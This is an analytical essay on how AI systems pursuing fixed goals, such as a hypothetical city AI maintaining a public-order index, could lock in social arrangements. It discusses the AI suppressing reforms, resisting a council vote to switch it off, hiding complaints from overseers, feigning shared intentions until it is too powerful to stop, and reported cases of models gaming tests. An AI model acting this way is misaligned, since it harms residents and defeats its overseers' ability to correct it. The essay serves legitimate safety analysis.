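# How AI systems pursuing fixed goals could lock in a social arrangement

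## What it means for an AI system to lock in a social arrangement

In research on the long-term future, lock-in is an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes for some important feature of the world. Human extinction would be such an event, and the founding of a permanent world government might be another. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that AI systems pursuing fixed goals could cause a less dramatic kind of lock-in, by keeping a society in an arrangement that its people would otherwise have changed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the 1960s as an example. If people had trained influential AI systems in that decade, the systems would have picked up its moral defects, and many people at the time would have seen no problem with that. Without continuous updating, those defects could have persisted in the systems' decisions long afterwards.

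No AI system has yet locked in a social arrangement. The argument that one could is about future systems, and how convincing it seems depends a lot on how one defines its terms.

### Goals and social arrangements

A social arrangement is a lasting pattern in how people live together, such as a form of government, a distribution of property or a set of norms. It can be large (a national constitution) or small (a city's custom of allowing marches through the centre on Saturdays).

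Saying that an AI system has a goal is mostly a way of predicting its behavior. We assume that the system will do things that help bring about some condition, at least when those things are easy, without considering its internal structure. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, and it does not imply that the system feels or wants anything. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, because we can predict its behavior rather well by expecting it to play strong moves.

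Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman rely on the intentional stance in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also point out that a system could store a goal in more than one way. Engineers might manage to write the goal as an explicit formula that scores outcomes, separate from everything else the system learns. Or the goal might be spread across many heuristics and habits of thought, as human values seem to be. New experience could shift a bundle of habits more easily than a formula, so how a goal is stored could affect how long it lasts.

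In a hypothetical city, the council puts an AI system in charge of the administration with a single instruction to kethe public-order index at or above 90. The index runs from 0 to 100 and falls when emergency calls, property damage, blocked streets and unlicensed gatherings increase. The system sets police rosters, grants and refuses permits, runs the buses and divides up the maintenance budget. When it takes over, the index is at 93 and most residents like the city well enough.

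The instruction doesn't refer to any social arrangement. But one kind of city produces a reading of 93, and a city changing into another kind may produce a reading of 85 for a few years. Would the system end up preventing that change?

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as an event that sharply reduces uncertainty about how a feature will turn out in the long run. The feature's long-run outcome must be notably uncertain before the event and much less uncertain afterwards, with fewer possibilities having more than a trivial probability.

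To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the feature is who decides how the city polices its streets two hundred years from now. Before the handover, a sensible estimate might be 40% for an elected council, 25% for a national ministry, 20% for neighbourhood assemblies and 15% for something else. If the estimate after the handover is 96% for the AI system and 4% for everything else, the handover has locked in the feature. If it is instead 35% for the council, 25% for the ministry, 15% for the assemblies, 15% for the AI system and 10% for something else, the feature is not locked in, because the probability is still spread across several outcomes.

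For these probabilities, Finnveden and his co-authors have in mind a very well-informed observer, one who has watched millions of civilisations like ours develop but still has to treat the weather, or the DNA of people not yet born, as random. As Finnveden told the newsletter Future Matters in an interview, people can be wrong about what will last, so a council that merely believes it has settled policing for good has not locked anything in. Someone can also be unsure about lock-in without contradiction. If they think it 50% likely that an institution is very stable, they think there is an even chance that the well-informed observer would bet heavily on its survival.

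Under this definition, the world can keep changing after lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of independent groups that send colonists into space in different directions, after which coordination between them becomes permanently infeasible, though a great deal else could still happen. The philosopher William MacAskill adds another case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, its form of government might later change dramatically, but which of the two countries it was could still shape everything that followed. A static society is therefore one possible result of lock-in, and it is the one that matters most for a system like the city's, whose goal is to keep a number at its current level.

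Finnveden and his co-authors worry most about global value lock-in. Before such an event, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Finnveden and his co-authors use the term only where this condition would last at least millions of years, though it need not be eternal.

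### Changes that nobody can make and changes that nobody will make

An older definition of lock-in is based on whether a civilisation is able to change its future. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which for him includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, and a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote his account, on which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gives the example of a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime rises to global power and humanity may never be able to escape.

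This is close to the everyday meaning of the word, and it works well for prisoners but less well for AI systems. To apply it, one has to decide whose abilities count and which options they really have. In one sense, the AI system could change the city's policing policy this afternoon, since it writes the rosters, but it won't, because a looser policy would bring the index below 90. The residents would happily change the policy but have no means of doing so. Ord's test gives different answers for the AI system and the residents, and no obvious fact about the city settles whose abilities should count.

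Finnveden and his co-authors avoid defining lock-in as the impossibility of change because they expect lock-in to come about largely through AI systems that people have designed to disfavor certain changes. Finnveden told Future Matters that, for such a system, it makes little sense to draw a strong distinction between disfavoring a change and being unable to make it. MacAskill also objects to the definition, because it leaves out people in power who could change their views and reform society but never will. He thinks they are among the central cases that the word "lock-in" ought to cover.

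I think they are right.

Probability is the better test of whether lock-in has happened, because it gives the same answer no matter who has control. Ability still matters for blame and repair, and for whether people can correct the system, which is discussed below.

### Stability, path dependence and slow change

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with lock-in.

Lock-in is an event, unlike stability, which is a property. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. A feature can also be stable against some influences but not others. If a city's AI system ignored protests, lobbying and newspaper editorials but obeyed any vote of the council, its policy would be stable against public pressure, but the council could still change it.

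Path dependence means that early events make later options harder to take. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the idea to the economists Brian Arthur, who showed how early chance events can fix a system's course, and Douglass North, who argued that high transaction costs keep inefficient institutions in place. After ten years, the city's clerks would have retired and its forms and databases would fit the AI system, so going back would be possible but very expensive.

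Writers disagree about whether lock-in differs in kind from path dependence. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. MacAskill sees no sharp boundary, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", and concludes that lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence. He must be right if lock-in is defined by probabilities, because probabilities come in degrees. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) keeps both terms and uses lock-in for the extreme case, where power, values or institutions become "effectively permanent".

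On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky contrasts lock-in, which he thinks could plausibly last for billions of years, with "dynamism", in which rulers and dominant ideologies change over decades, centuries or millennia. This is a high standard for lock-in, since even an empire that lasted about 2,000 years, twenty times as long as the Aztec empire, would still count as dynamism.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" in a different sense, to mean that confident false beliefs become entrenched across a population through feedback loops, including those between people and language models. Such beliefs could help keep a social arrangement in place, but they are not themselves the arrangement.

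### Two hard cases

Many countries entrench their constitutions, often by requiring a supermajority for any change (Rothwell 2017). Entrenchment in the legal sense is modest; the constitutional-law blog I-CONnect describes it as a departure from an institution's default rules that makes it harder for the institution to change the law in some area. Ord's test is hard to apply here because the answer depends on whom one asks, as a bare majority cannot change the text but a large one can. By the probability test, ratification usually narrows the long-run future only somewhat, because amendment, reinterpretation, revolution and invasion all remain possible. This is path dependence, and it is quite strong in the American case, where MacAskill observes that the founders' liberal values have persisted in modified but recognisable form for some 250 years. He thinks they could last far longer if AI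 systems one day enforced institutions built on them. The difference would lie in the enforcement, since the constitution's wording might hardly change.

The other case is a bigger problem for the probability test. One society has argued about its values for centuries and heard nearly every objection. It is now very unlikely to change its mind, although it would listen to a new argument. In another society, one ruler has rashly fixed his current best guess about how everyone should live. The well-informed observer gives both the same tiny chance of change. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore counts both as equally locked in, and acknowledges this as a weakness of its definition.

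This weakness is real but tolerable. If somebody produced a good reason to change, the thoughtful society would probably respond, and the rash one would not. Probability shows whether the future has narrowed, and this further test helps show whether that is a problem. The test is also useful for the city, because a chart of the index looks equally flat whether residents debate the target every few years and keep choosing 90 or the system blocks every attempt to revise the target.

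### The argument in four premises

The argument that the city's system could lock in a social arrangement runs as follows.

1. Social change threatens the system's goal.
2. The system keeps that goal over time.
3. The system has the power to prevent the change.
4. People cannot correct the system, or do not.

If all four conditions hold for long enough, the arrangement persists whether or not the residents would have kept it. If any one is missing, that conclusion fails. The system has no reason to act against a housing reform movement that doesn't affect the index. If retraining replaces the goal, the system stops holding the arrangement in place. A system that can only write reports will record an index of 82 but can't change anything in the streets. And if the council can lower the target to 80 at its next meeting, and does, the interference lasts only until then.

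The fourth premise covers two different failures. People may be unable to correct a system because it resists them, which is why researchers study corrigibility, the property of a system that lets its overseers change it or switch it off. They may also leave a system uncorrected because they don't notice what it prevents or because they approve of it. For example, few residents will notice the absence of a march that was denied a permit. MacAskill describes an extreme case of approval, in which the rulers of a future dictatorship design the population to endorse the regime and so no longer need surveillance to stay in power.

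An argument with four premises is weaker than it feels. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 24% chance. Each estimate has to take the earlier premises into account because the premises are not independent. A system strong enough to stop a citywide movement may also be strong enough to stop the council, so if the premise about power is true, correction is more likely to fail.

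Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman support only part of this. They argue that AI-run institutions could preserve a goal and enforce it for millions of years, given enough investment and the backing of most of the world's economic and military powers. They say that their claim is about feasibility, and they mostly leave aside how likely this is. They also have in mind people who set out to build something lasting, whereas the city council wanted quiet streets. It would take a separate argument to show that such an ordinary goal would set a system against social change, and that people would then fail to step in.

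The premises can all be weaker if the conclusion is only that the system keeps the city from changing for fifteen years. The index has to conflict with only some of the changes that residents want, and the goal has to last only as long as the contract. Control of permits and police rosters might give the system enough power, and a few inattentive councils would be enough for correction to fail. This would not count as lock-in by any of the definitions above, since the city's long-run future would stay wide open. But it could still last for a good part of a resident's adult life, and longer if those who benefit use the time to secure the next fifteen years.

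## Goals to keep a social condition in being

A city council might tell its AI system to keep the public-order index at 90 or above, rather than just raise it to 90. When the index is at 93, the city meets both goals. If a reform movement then starts blocking streets, a system that only had to reach 90 has already succeeded, but one that has to maintain that level can still fail if the protests push the index below 90.

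### Reaching a condition and keeping it

Programmers of software agents use the standard terms "achievement goal" and "maintenance goal" for this difference. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) defines an achievement goal as one that an agent adopts to bring about a particular state and drops once that state is reached. A maintenance goal requires a state to be true and stay true indefinitely. In the paper's example of a Mars rover, measuring a rock is an achievement goal, while keeping enough charge in the battery to get back to base is a maintenance goal, which the rover still has no matter how many rocks it has measured.

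In this notation, an achievement goal is achieve(k, S, F), where k is the context that must hold before the goal applies, S is the success condition and F is the failure condition. A maintenance goal is maintain(k, m, S, F), where m is the condition to keep. Once k becomes true, the agent maintains m until it believes that S or F is true. The word "success" is a bit misleading for a maintenance goal, because S means only that the goal is no longer needed, as it would be if the rover retired to its base for good.

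Temporal logic, the logic of statements whose truth can change over time, has a pair of operators for the same contrast. If the history of the city is treated as a sequence of states, one for each month, then "eventually p", written ◇p, is true if p holds in at least one month, and "always p", written □p, is true if p holds in every month. A single month in which p holds establishes ◇p, but no number of such months establishes □p, because p could fail in the next month and one failure is enough to refute it.

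Agent programs allow for breaches, which □p does not. Harland and colleagues assume that agents are fallible, so the agent tries to restore m after a breach, and the goal continues. They also include conditions for ending the goal, S and F, which the city council left out. Its instruction has only k, "the system is in charge", and m, "the index is at or above 90". *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a time t after which the agent drops the goal. A council could easily forget to set such a time, since people rarely think about when they would want to stop maintaining public order.

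### Repair and prevention

An agent can maintain a condition m reactively or proactively. A reactive agent waits until it believes that m is false and then adopts a temporary goal to restore it. If a proactive agent predicts that m will become false, it adopts a temporary goal to prevent that. In the life cycle that Harland and colleagues describe, the agent otherwise stays in a "Monitoring" state, where it only checks on m.

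Suppose a tenants' campaign in the city is planning a summer of marches. A reactive system does nothing until the index drops to 88 in June, then puts more officers on the streets until it recovers. A proactive system predicts the drop in March. In April it refuses the march permits and reroutes buses away from the hall where the campaign meets, and the index stays at 93 all year.

Prevention removes the evidence that would show whether it was necessary. If the forecast was wrong and the marches would have been peaceful, the index would still have read 93, so neither the council nor the system detects the mistake.

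Engineers nevertheless have good reasons to prefer prevention. Wu and colleagues simulated rovers on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each with a 40-unit battery and a random list of places to visit. The reactive rovers had to keep their charge above 20 units, while the proactive rovers only had to keep more charge than they needed to return to the depot. The proactive rovers used less power on average over 100 runs. One drawback of reactive maintenance, they explain, is that an agent that cannot predict a breach needs a more conservative threshold. A purely reactive city system would have the same problem, and its designers might set the alarm at 92 to protect a limit of 90. The system would then act against some changes that would never have broken the limit.

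One limit of the rover as a model of the city is that the threats to its battery come mostly from its own plans. Harland and colleagues suggest that it should suspend or abandon a plan that would breach a maintenance goal. In the simulation, a rover with nowhere left to visit and no breach to repair waits, because nothing else on the grid will drain its battery. In the city, other people's actions will move the index even if the system waits, so prevention often means interfering to stop changes that other people would have brought about.

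### What a reform movement costs the system

To estimate how strong the incentive to interfere is, suppose, with invented numbers, that the system receives a reward of 1 for every month in which the index is at or above 90. If the city ever loses the condition, the loss is permanent and the system receives no further reward. The system also discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 a month, so next month's reward counts for 0.99 today and the following month's for 0.9801.

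If the condition is certain to last, the system's future is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Now a reform movement appears, and with it a 1% chance each month of losing the condition. The system collects 1 this month. With probability 0.99 it will be in the same position next month, and that position counts for 0.99 of its value today. If V is the value of the system's future,

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.3.

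The loss is on average more than eight years away, but the threat of it still halves the value of the future. Removing the movement is therefore worth about 50 times the current month's reward, which is enough to justify some reckless behaviour. A crackdown with a 60% chance of ending the movement and a 40% chance of wrecking the index for good would be worth about 60 times the monthly reward to the system, compared with 50 for leaving the movement alone.

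The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row after the top one changes a single assumption.

| Case | Value without the movement | Value with the movement | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| Monthly risk of 0.1% | 100 | 91.0 | 9.0 |
| Discount factor of 0.90 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Each loss lasts three years, after which the risk resumes | 100 | 76.9 | 23.1 |
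| Instruction expires after five years | 45.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 |
| Instruction expires after one year | 11.4 | 10.8 | 0.6 |

A system has little incentive to interfere with the movement if it is short-sighted or if its instruction expires in twelve months. The second case is a good argument for setting the expiry time t that Wu and colleagues include in their definition. The incentive also depends on whether the loss is permanent. If reform would disrupt the city for three years and then leave it as orderly as before, the incentive falls by more than half, but it is still worth 23 months of reward.

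The calculation does not favour repression as such. If the tenants want their roofs mended, mending them removes the risk as effectively as refusing the permits, and a sensible system would choose whichever cost less. The incentive to repress is strongest when the residents want something that lowers the index, such as the freedom to hold street assemblies, because then no concession will work. The same calculation applies to anything else that threatens the reward, including a council vote to switch the system off.

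An achievement goal would change the system's incentives. Suppose the council had promised a single payment of 100 when the index reached 90. With the index at 93, the system would already have the payment, no later event could take it away, and the system would gain nothing by removing the reform movement. Before the index reached 90, the system would have had a reason to oppose anything that hindered its rise to that level.

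The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a goal of this type would end an AI system's activity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), according to John Danaher's account of the book for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, Bostrom imagines an AI system with the goal of making a million paperclips. A sensible reasoner never assigns zero probability to having miscounted, so the system keeps making paperclips to reduce the remaining doubt. Telling it to stop at 95% confidence might not help, because it might reach 95% by a method no human would have chosen.

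This is a real problem for a system that loses nothing by acting. If acting carries even a small penalty, the problem mostly goes away. With a payment of 100 and a one-in-a-million doubt, another round of checking is worth at most 0.0001. The doubt would also lead the city's system to inspect its sensors, which is a nuisance but gives it no reason to oppose the tenants. A system's incentive to oppose social change comes from having something it could still lose to that change.

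### How the instruction can go wrong

The arithmetic treats the index as an accurate measure of public order. If the index captured everything residents wanted from public order, they might accept a good deal of interference to protect it. Goal misspecification, a mismatch between the goal people gave a system and what they wanted, makes the interference much harder to defend.

The most obvious mismatch is between the index and the order it is meant to measure. The index falls when people block streets or gather without a licence, so a peaceful crowd outside the town hall lowers it. Violence inside a home doesn't affect it until somebody calls for help. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary on the dangers of obedient AI, describes a hypothetical system that meets a request to eliminate poverty by redefining the word. The commentary reports no experiments, and a real system might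 not do this, but the example shows how easily a social goal and its measure can diverge.

The system can also raise the index by suppressing complaints. It could put the emergency line behind a long recorded menu, so that half the callers give up. It could send officers to visit anyone who reports a disturbance, and after a few visits people would stop reporting. Researchers call this reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Suppressing complaints would also hide problems from the city council, which relies on complaints to find out about them.

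Missing exceptions are a more mundane problem. If asked, the council would have said that a funeral procession, a lawful strike, or a crowd filling the square to celebrate the local football team's cup win was not disorder. Nobody asked, so the instruction contains none of these exceptions, and the system counts them all as blocked streets. The council can add exceptions only as it thinks of them.

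A vaguer instruction wouldn't necessarily be safer. Suppose the council scraps the index and tells the system to preserve what citizens value, and the engineers fill this in from a survey in the year of deployment. The phrase could mean what citizens value at any given time or what they valued in that year. If it means what they valued in that year, a resident who later changes her mind about cars in the city centre has moved away from the target, and the system has a reason to change her mind back. (A later section discusses a similar difficulty with systems that penalise any departure from a fixed starting point.) Following citizens' current values avoids this problem but creates a milder one, because the system's job would be easier if residents came to value things that were cheap to provide.

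In all these cases a careful council could in principle have found the mistake on the day it gave the instruction, but sometimes there is no mistake to find at that point. When the council wrote the index, for example, nearly every unlicensed gathering in the city might have been a fight between rival gangs, and residents of all political views might have wanted fewer of them. Ten years later the gangs have gone, and most unlicensed gatherings are street assemblies where neighbours settle disputes that the courts are too slow to handle. The instruction is now wrong, although its wording hasn't changed.

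This case matters most for lock-in because better drafting and more testing before deployment would not have prevented it. The notation of Harland and colleagues can represent it with the condition S, which marks when the goal's purpose has elapsed. But the council would have had to describe in advance the circumstances in which its instruction would stop making sense, and it could hardly have described street assemblies that didn't exist yet.

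### Bostrom's smiles and Williamson's humanoids

Bostrom calls one kind of failure perverse instantiation. The notes for *Superintelligence 12*, a session of an online reading group on his book, explain it as a case where the AI does what people ask, but the easiest way to do it is unforeseen and destructive. His example is the goal of making people smile. The programmers have jokes in mind, but the AI system paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile because that works better. When the programmers rule out directly interfering with facial muscles, the system stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom gives several more versions, including a goal of making people happy, which the system meets by putting electrodes in their pleasure centres.

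An instantiation of a goal is perverse if the people who set the goal would reject it on sight. In the city's case, a permanent curfew would be perverse, even though it would score very well on the index. A method can be unforeseen without being perverse. If the system found that fights break out when two pubs empty onto the same square at midnight, and changed the bus times, the council would be delighted with the solution.

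Danaher quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which doesn't connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to the right person. The comparison fits Bostrom's scenario, where a near miss could end in disaster because the AI system has overwhelming power and can push its goal to an extreme. The city's system controls only police rosters and bus timetables, so a slightly wrong goal would probably give slightly wrong results for a long time, and residents might find these harder to notice than a disaster.

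Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) is closer to this report's subject because its goal is already social. Underhill, who sells household robots in a small town, faces new competition from machines called humanoids, which all follow one Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". After he drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him and explains that driving is too dangerous for humans, so every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Another tells him that human enterprise is no longer necessary and asks him to sign over his business. By the end, the humanoids supervise everything people do. They operate on the brains of anyone who resists, and the patients then say they are happy.

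The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics had made benevolent robots familiar to the magazine's readers. Williamson's robots are benevolent too. Guarding people from harm is a maintenance goal with no end point, and the humanoids pursue it proactively, by taking over the driving before anyone has an accident. The directive makes no exception for risks that people choose to take. It also requires the humanoids to obey people, but when obeying someone would expose them to harm, guarding takes priority. The Kirkus Reviews review of *The Humanoids*, a volume containing both the story and Williamson's later novel, observes that the directive ends up forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new. This follows without malice or misreading by the humanoids, since new things tend to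 carry unknown risks.

The directive may also have been right when Sledge wrote it. He invented the humanoids after a discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet. He made them proof against human interference so that nobody could use them for war, but fifty years later he is a refugee from them.

The story is very weak evidence about real AI systems, because Williamson simply gives the humanoids a directive that never changes, power over whole planets and immunity to correction, all of which the argument for lock-in has to establish. But it illustrates how a system with a goal to maintain one condition may overturn many existing customs to secure that condition before it starts defending the result. The humanoids put Underhill's trade out of business within days and take over the police.

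### Would the system understand what the council meant?

One view is that perverse instantiation is a fault of unintelligent machines and will disappear as they improve. On this view, a capable AI system would surely know that people who ask for smiles don't want paralysis, and that a council that asks for order doesn't want a curfew.

Bostrom accepts that "the AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would consider their intentions only when that served its goal, for example by helping it pretend to share them until it was too powerful to stop.

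The reply shows that an AI system could understand an intention without acting on it, but not that this will happen in practice. Danaher notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think the worry assumes a particular style of AI, one that developers need not build. Bostrom was picturing a system with its goal written out in code, whereas developers train today's language models on human language and human judgements. The intended meaning of an instruction could therefore become part of what guides a model's behaviour. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, and most of the recent evidence comes from coding tests.

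In some of these tests, models acted against people's wishes despite evidently understanding them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post from an organisation that tests AI models, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting a task's set-up. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them, and their answers showed an understanding that users wouldn't approve. This is close to Bostrom's separation of understanding from motive, though these systems are far weaker than the ones he had in mind.

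A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

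The model cheated often enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR wanted to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these figures as robust. It also warns that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

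However, models can be good at a task without exploiting the score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark (2026)* gave models tool-use tasks and counted how often they took an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, never did, and they completed 86% and 88% of the tasks. GPT-4o took a shortcut 0.9% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9%.

*EvalSafetyGap* compares that last figure with the 0.6% rate for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. This training seems to have changed what the model did with its understanding of the tasks, since DeepSeek-V3 seems unlikely to have understood them twenty times better. However, a comparison within one family of models can only suggest this. The survey also warns against pooling rates from different tests, because they depend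 so much on the task and the surrounding software. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol and the zeros for the Claude models can therefore both be accurate.

Low rates of misbehaviour also call for some caution. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour is therefore hard to interpret from the outside, especially in a system that, like the city's, can affect how its overseers measure it.

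None of these tests involved a social goal or ran for years, so we can only infer from them how a system running a city would behave. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on hard programming problems and found that nearly all the models at some point searched for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Its definition of cheating is broad and includes some searches of the computer that an honest engineer might make. The pattern may still carry over to a city system. If difficulty triggers the shortcuts, the system could behave well through ten quiet years. It would have the most reason to tamper with the emergency line when order was hard to keep by honest means, which is likely to be when residents were trying to change the city.

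Finally, suppose the city gets a system that always does what the council meant. This would solve the problems with the curfew, the emergency line and probably the funeral processions. It would help less with the street assemblies, because the council had no view about them when it wrote its instruction, so the system could not find one by understanding the council's intentions better. And if the council did mean the city to stay as it was, a perfectly faithful system would keep it that way.

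## AI systems that measure change against a fixed starting point

A system can also resist social change because of a safety precaution. Suppose the city council, worried about what its new system might break, asks the engineers to make it change the city as little as possible while it does its work. Researchers studied penalties for causing change mainly between 2016 and 2021. They found that the most obvious penalty, which measures change against a fixed starting point, gives a system a reason to stop everyone else from changing things too. Their evidence comes from mathematics and very small simulations.

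### Why designers penalise side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an example that later papers reuse. A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything the robot shouldn't damage. A general penalty for changing the room would save the designer from writing that list.

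The rationale is that people have already arranged the room to suit them, so an accidental change is more likely to make it worse than better. That assumption is safe for a living room, but when applied to a society it is a political opinion that people who want reform don't share.

In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind that they revised in 2019, the agent's total reward at each step is

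task reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and s′ is the reference state against which the agent measures change. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how much that deviation counts. With a good β, the agent will still make an omelette, since that is worth some broken eggs, but it will walk around the vase because the detour takes only a few seconds.

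### Three reference states

Krakovna and colleagues compare three reference states, which they call baselines:

- The starting state is the state of the world when the agent began work.
- The inaction state is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction state is the state the world would be in now if the agent had skipped only its last action.

Ten years after the handover, the starting state is the city as it was at the handover. The inaction state is a hypothetical present-day city whose residents lived through the same decade without the system. The stepwise inaction state is nearly identical to today's city, including every reform residents have made.

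Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction state in *Conservative Agency* (2019) and observed that each choice of baseline reflects an assumption about where good arrangements come from. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. One who uses the inaction state assumes that processes then under way would have put it in good order. One who uses the stepwise inaction state assumes that people and processes keep readjusting to what the agent does.

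The starting state is the only thing that ties the system to a particular date. *Concrete Problems* warned that an agent that measures change against this state would "resist any other source of change", including the actions of other agents.

Much also depends on how the designer describes a state. The same paper mentions a spinning fan, which is either constant or constantly changing, depending on the description. Similarly, if the description of a city records which streets are full, a march through the centre every Saturday is a weekly departure from the starting state, but if it records the city's customs, stopping the march is the departure.

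### What a reform costs the system

The designer must also choose the measure d. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which counts the options that a change removes. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can eventually get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. Then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state y in S. In words, relative reachability is the share of all states that the agent could reach from the reference state but can't reach from the actual one. Because of the "max", gaining an option doesn't offset losing another.

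Suppose the city has three possible arrangements for policing. In A, today's arrangement, the council runs the police. In B, neighbourhood assemblies do, and in C, a national ministry does. People in A can keep A or move to B or C. A reform to B disbands the police force and sells its stations, and for the sake of the example nobody can ever reverse it, so people in B can reach only B. (Strictly, R measures what the agent can reach, but assume for now that this makes no difference.)

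Residents vote for B, and the system has nothing to do with it. Measured from the starting state A, the city has lost A and C but still has B, so the deviation is

(1/3) × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 0)] = 2/3.

Residents would have made the reform without the system, so the inaction state is also B and the deviation from it is zero.

The table also shows what happens if the system blocks the reform and the city stays in A. It includes a variant of the measure that counts gains in reachability as well as losses.

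| Reference state | What the measure counts | Deviation if the reform goes ahead | Deviation if the system blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Losses only | 2/3 | 0 |
| Starting state | All differences | 2/3 | 0 |
| Inaction state | Losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction state | All differences | 0 | 2/3 |

If the starting state is the baseline, the system can avoid the whole penalty by blocking the reform. Suppose β is 3 and the system still earns its monthly reward of 1 for public order. The reform would then leave it with a net loss of 2 every month, permanently. At the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, this loss totals 200, twice the most the system could earn from the index. The system would do better to let the index collapse than to let the reform go ahead.

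When the penalty measures change from the inaction state and counts only losses, it gives the system no reason either to block the reform or to allow it. If the reform would lower the index for a while, the system refuses the permits because of its maintenance goal. The penalty protects the residents' choice only in the bottom row.

All of these versions give almost no penalty to a reform that people can undo. If residents could return from B to A in one step, the deviation from the starting state would be zero. In a discounted variant, where a state counts for 1% less with each step needed to reach it, the deviation would be about 0.007. The penalty therefore falls mainly on permanent reforms, but people sometimes want a reform to be permanent. The abolition of slavery was meant to prevent slavery from returning, and relative reachability would penalize that like the loss of any other reachable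 state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. Whoever supplied the feedback would then decide which arrangements later generations may give up.

### The sushi restaurant

To test these incentives, Krakovna and colleagues built several gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. One is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's moves, the belt carries a dish one square closer to a human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there by going past the dish or by stepping onto the belt and knocking the dish off, and both routes are the same length.

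The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and improves those estimates by trial and error. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant interference, which here was taking the dish away before the human could eat it.

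Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 because it left the dish alone most of the time. When the penalty was measured from the starting state, the agent scored 0 with both relative reachability and attainable utility, a measure from Turner and colleagues that compares how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, so it avoids a penalty by removing the dish from the belt. With either of the inaction reference states, all the penalties gave nearly perfect scores.

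The choice of β can't explain the zeros, because the agent interfered at all eight values. However, it lost nothing by interfering in this restaurant, so even a tiny penalty could be enough to make it do so. The result doesn't show how much an agent would give up to interfere.

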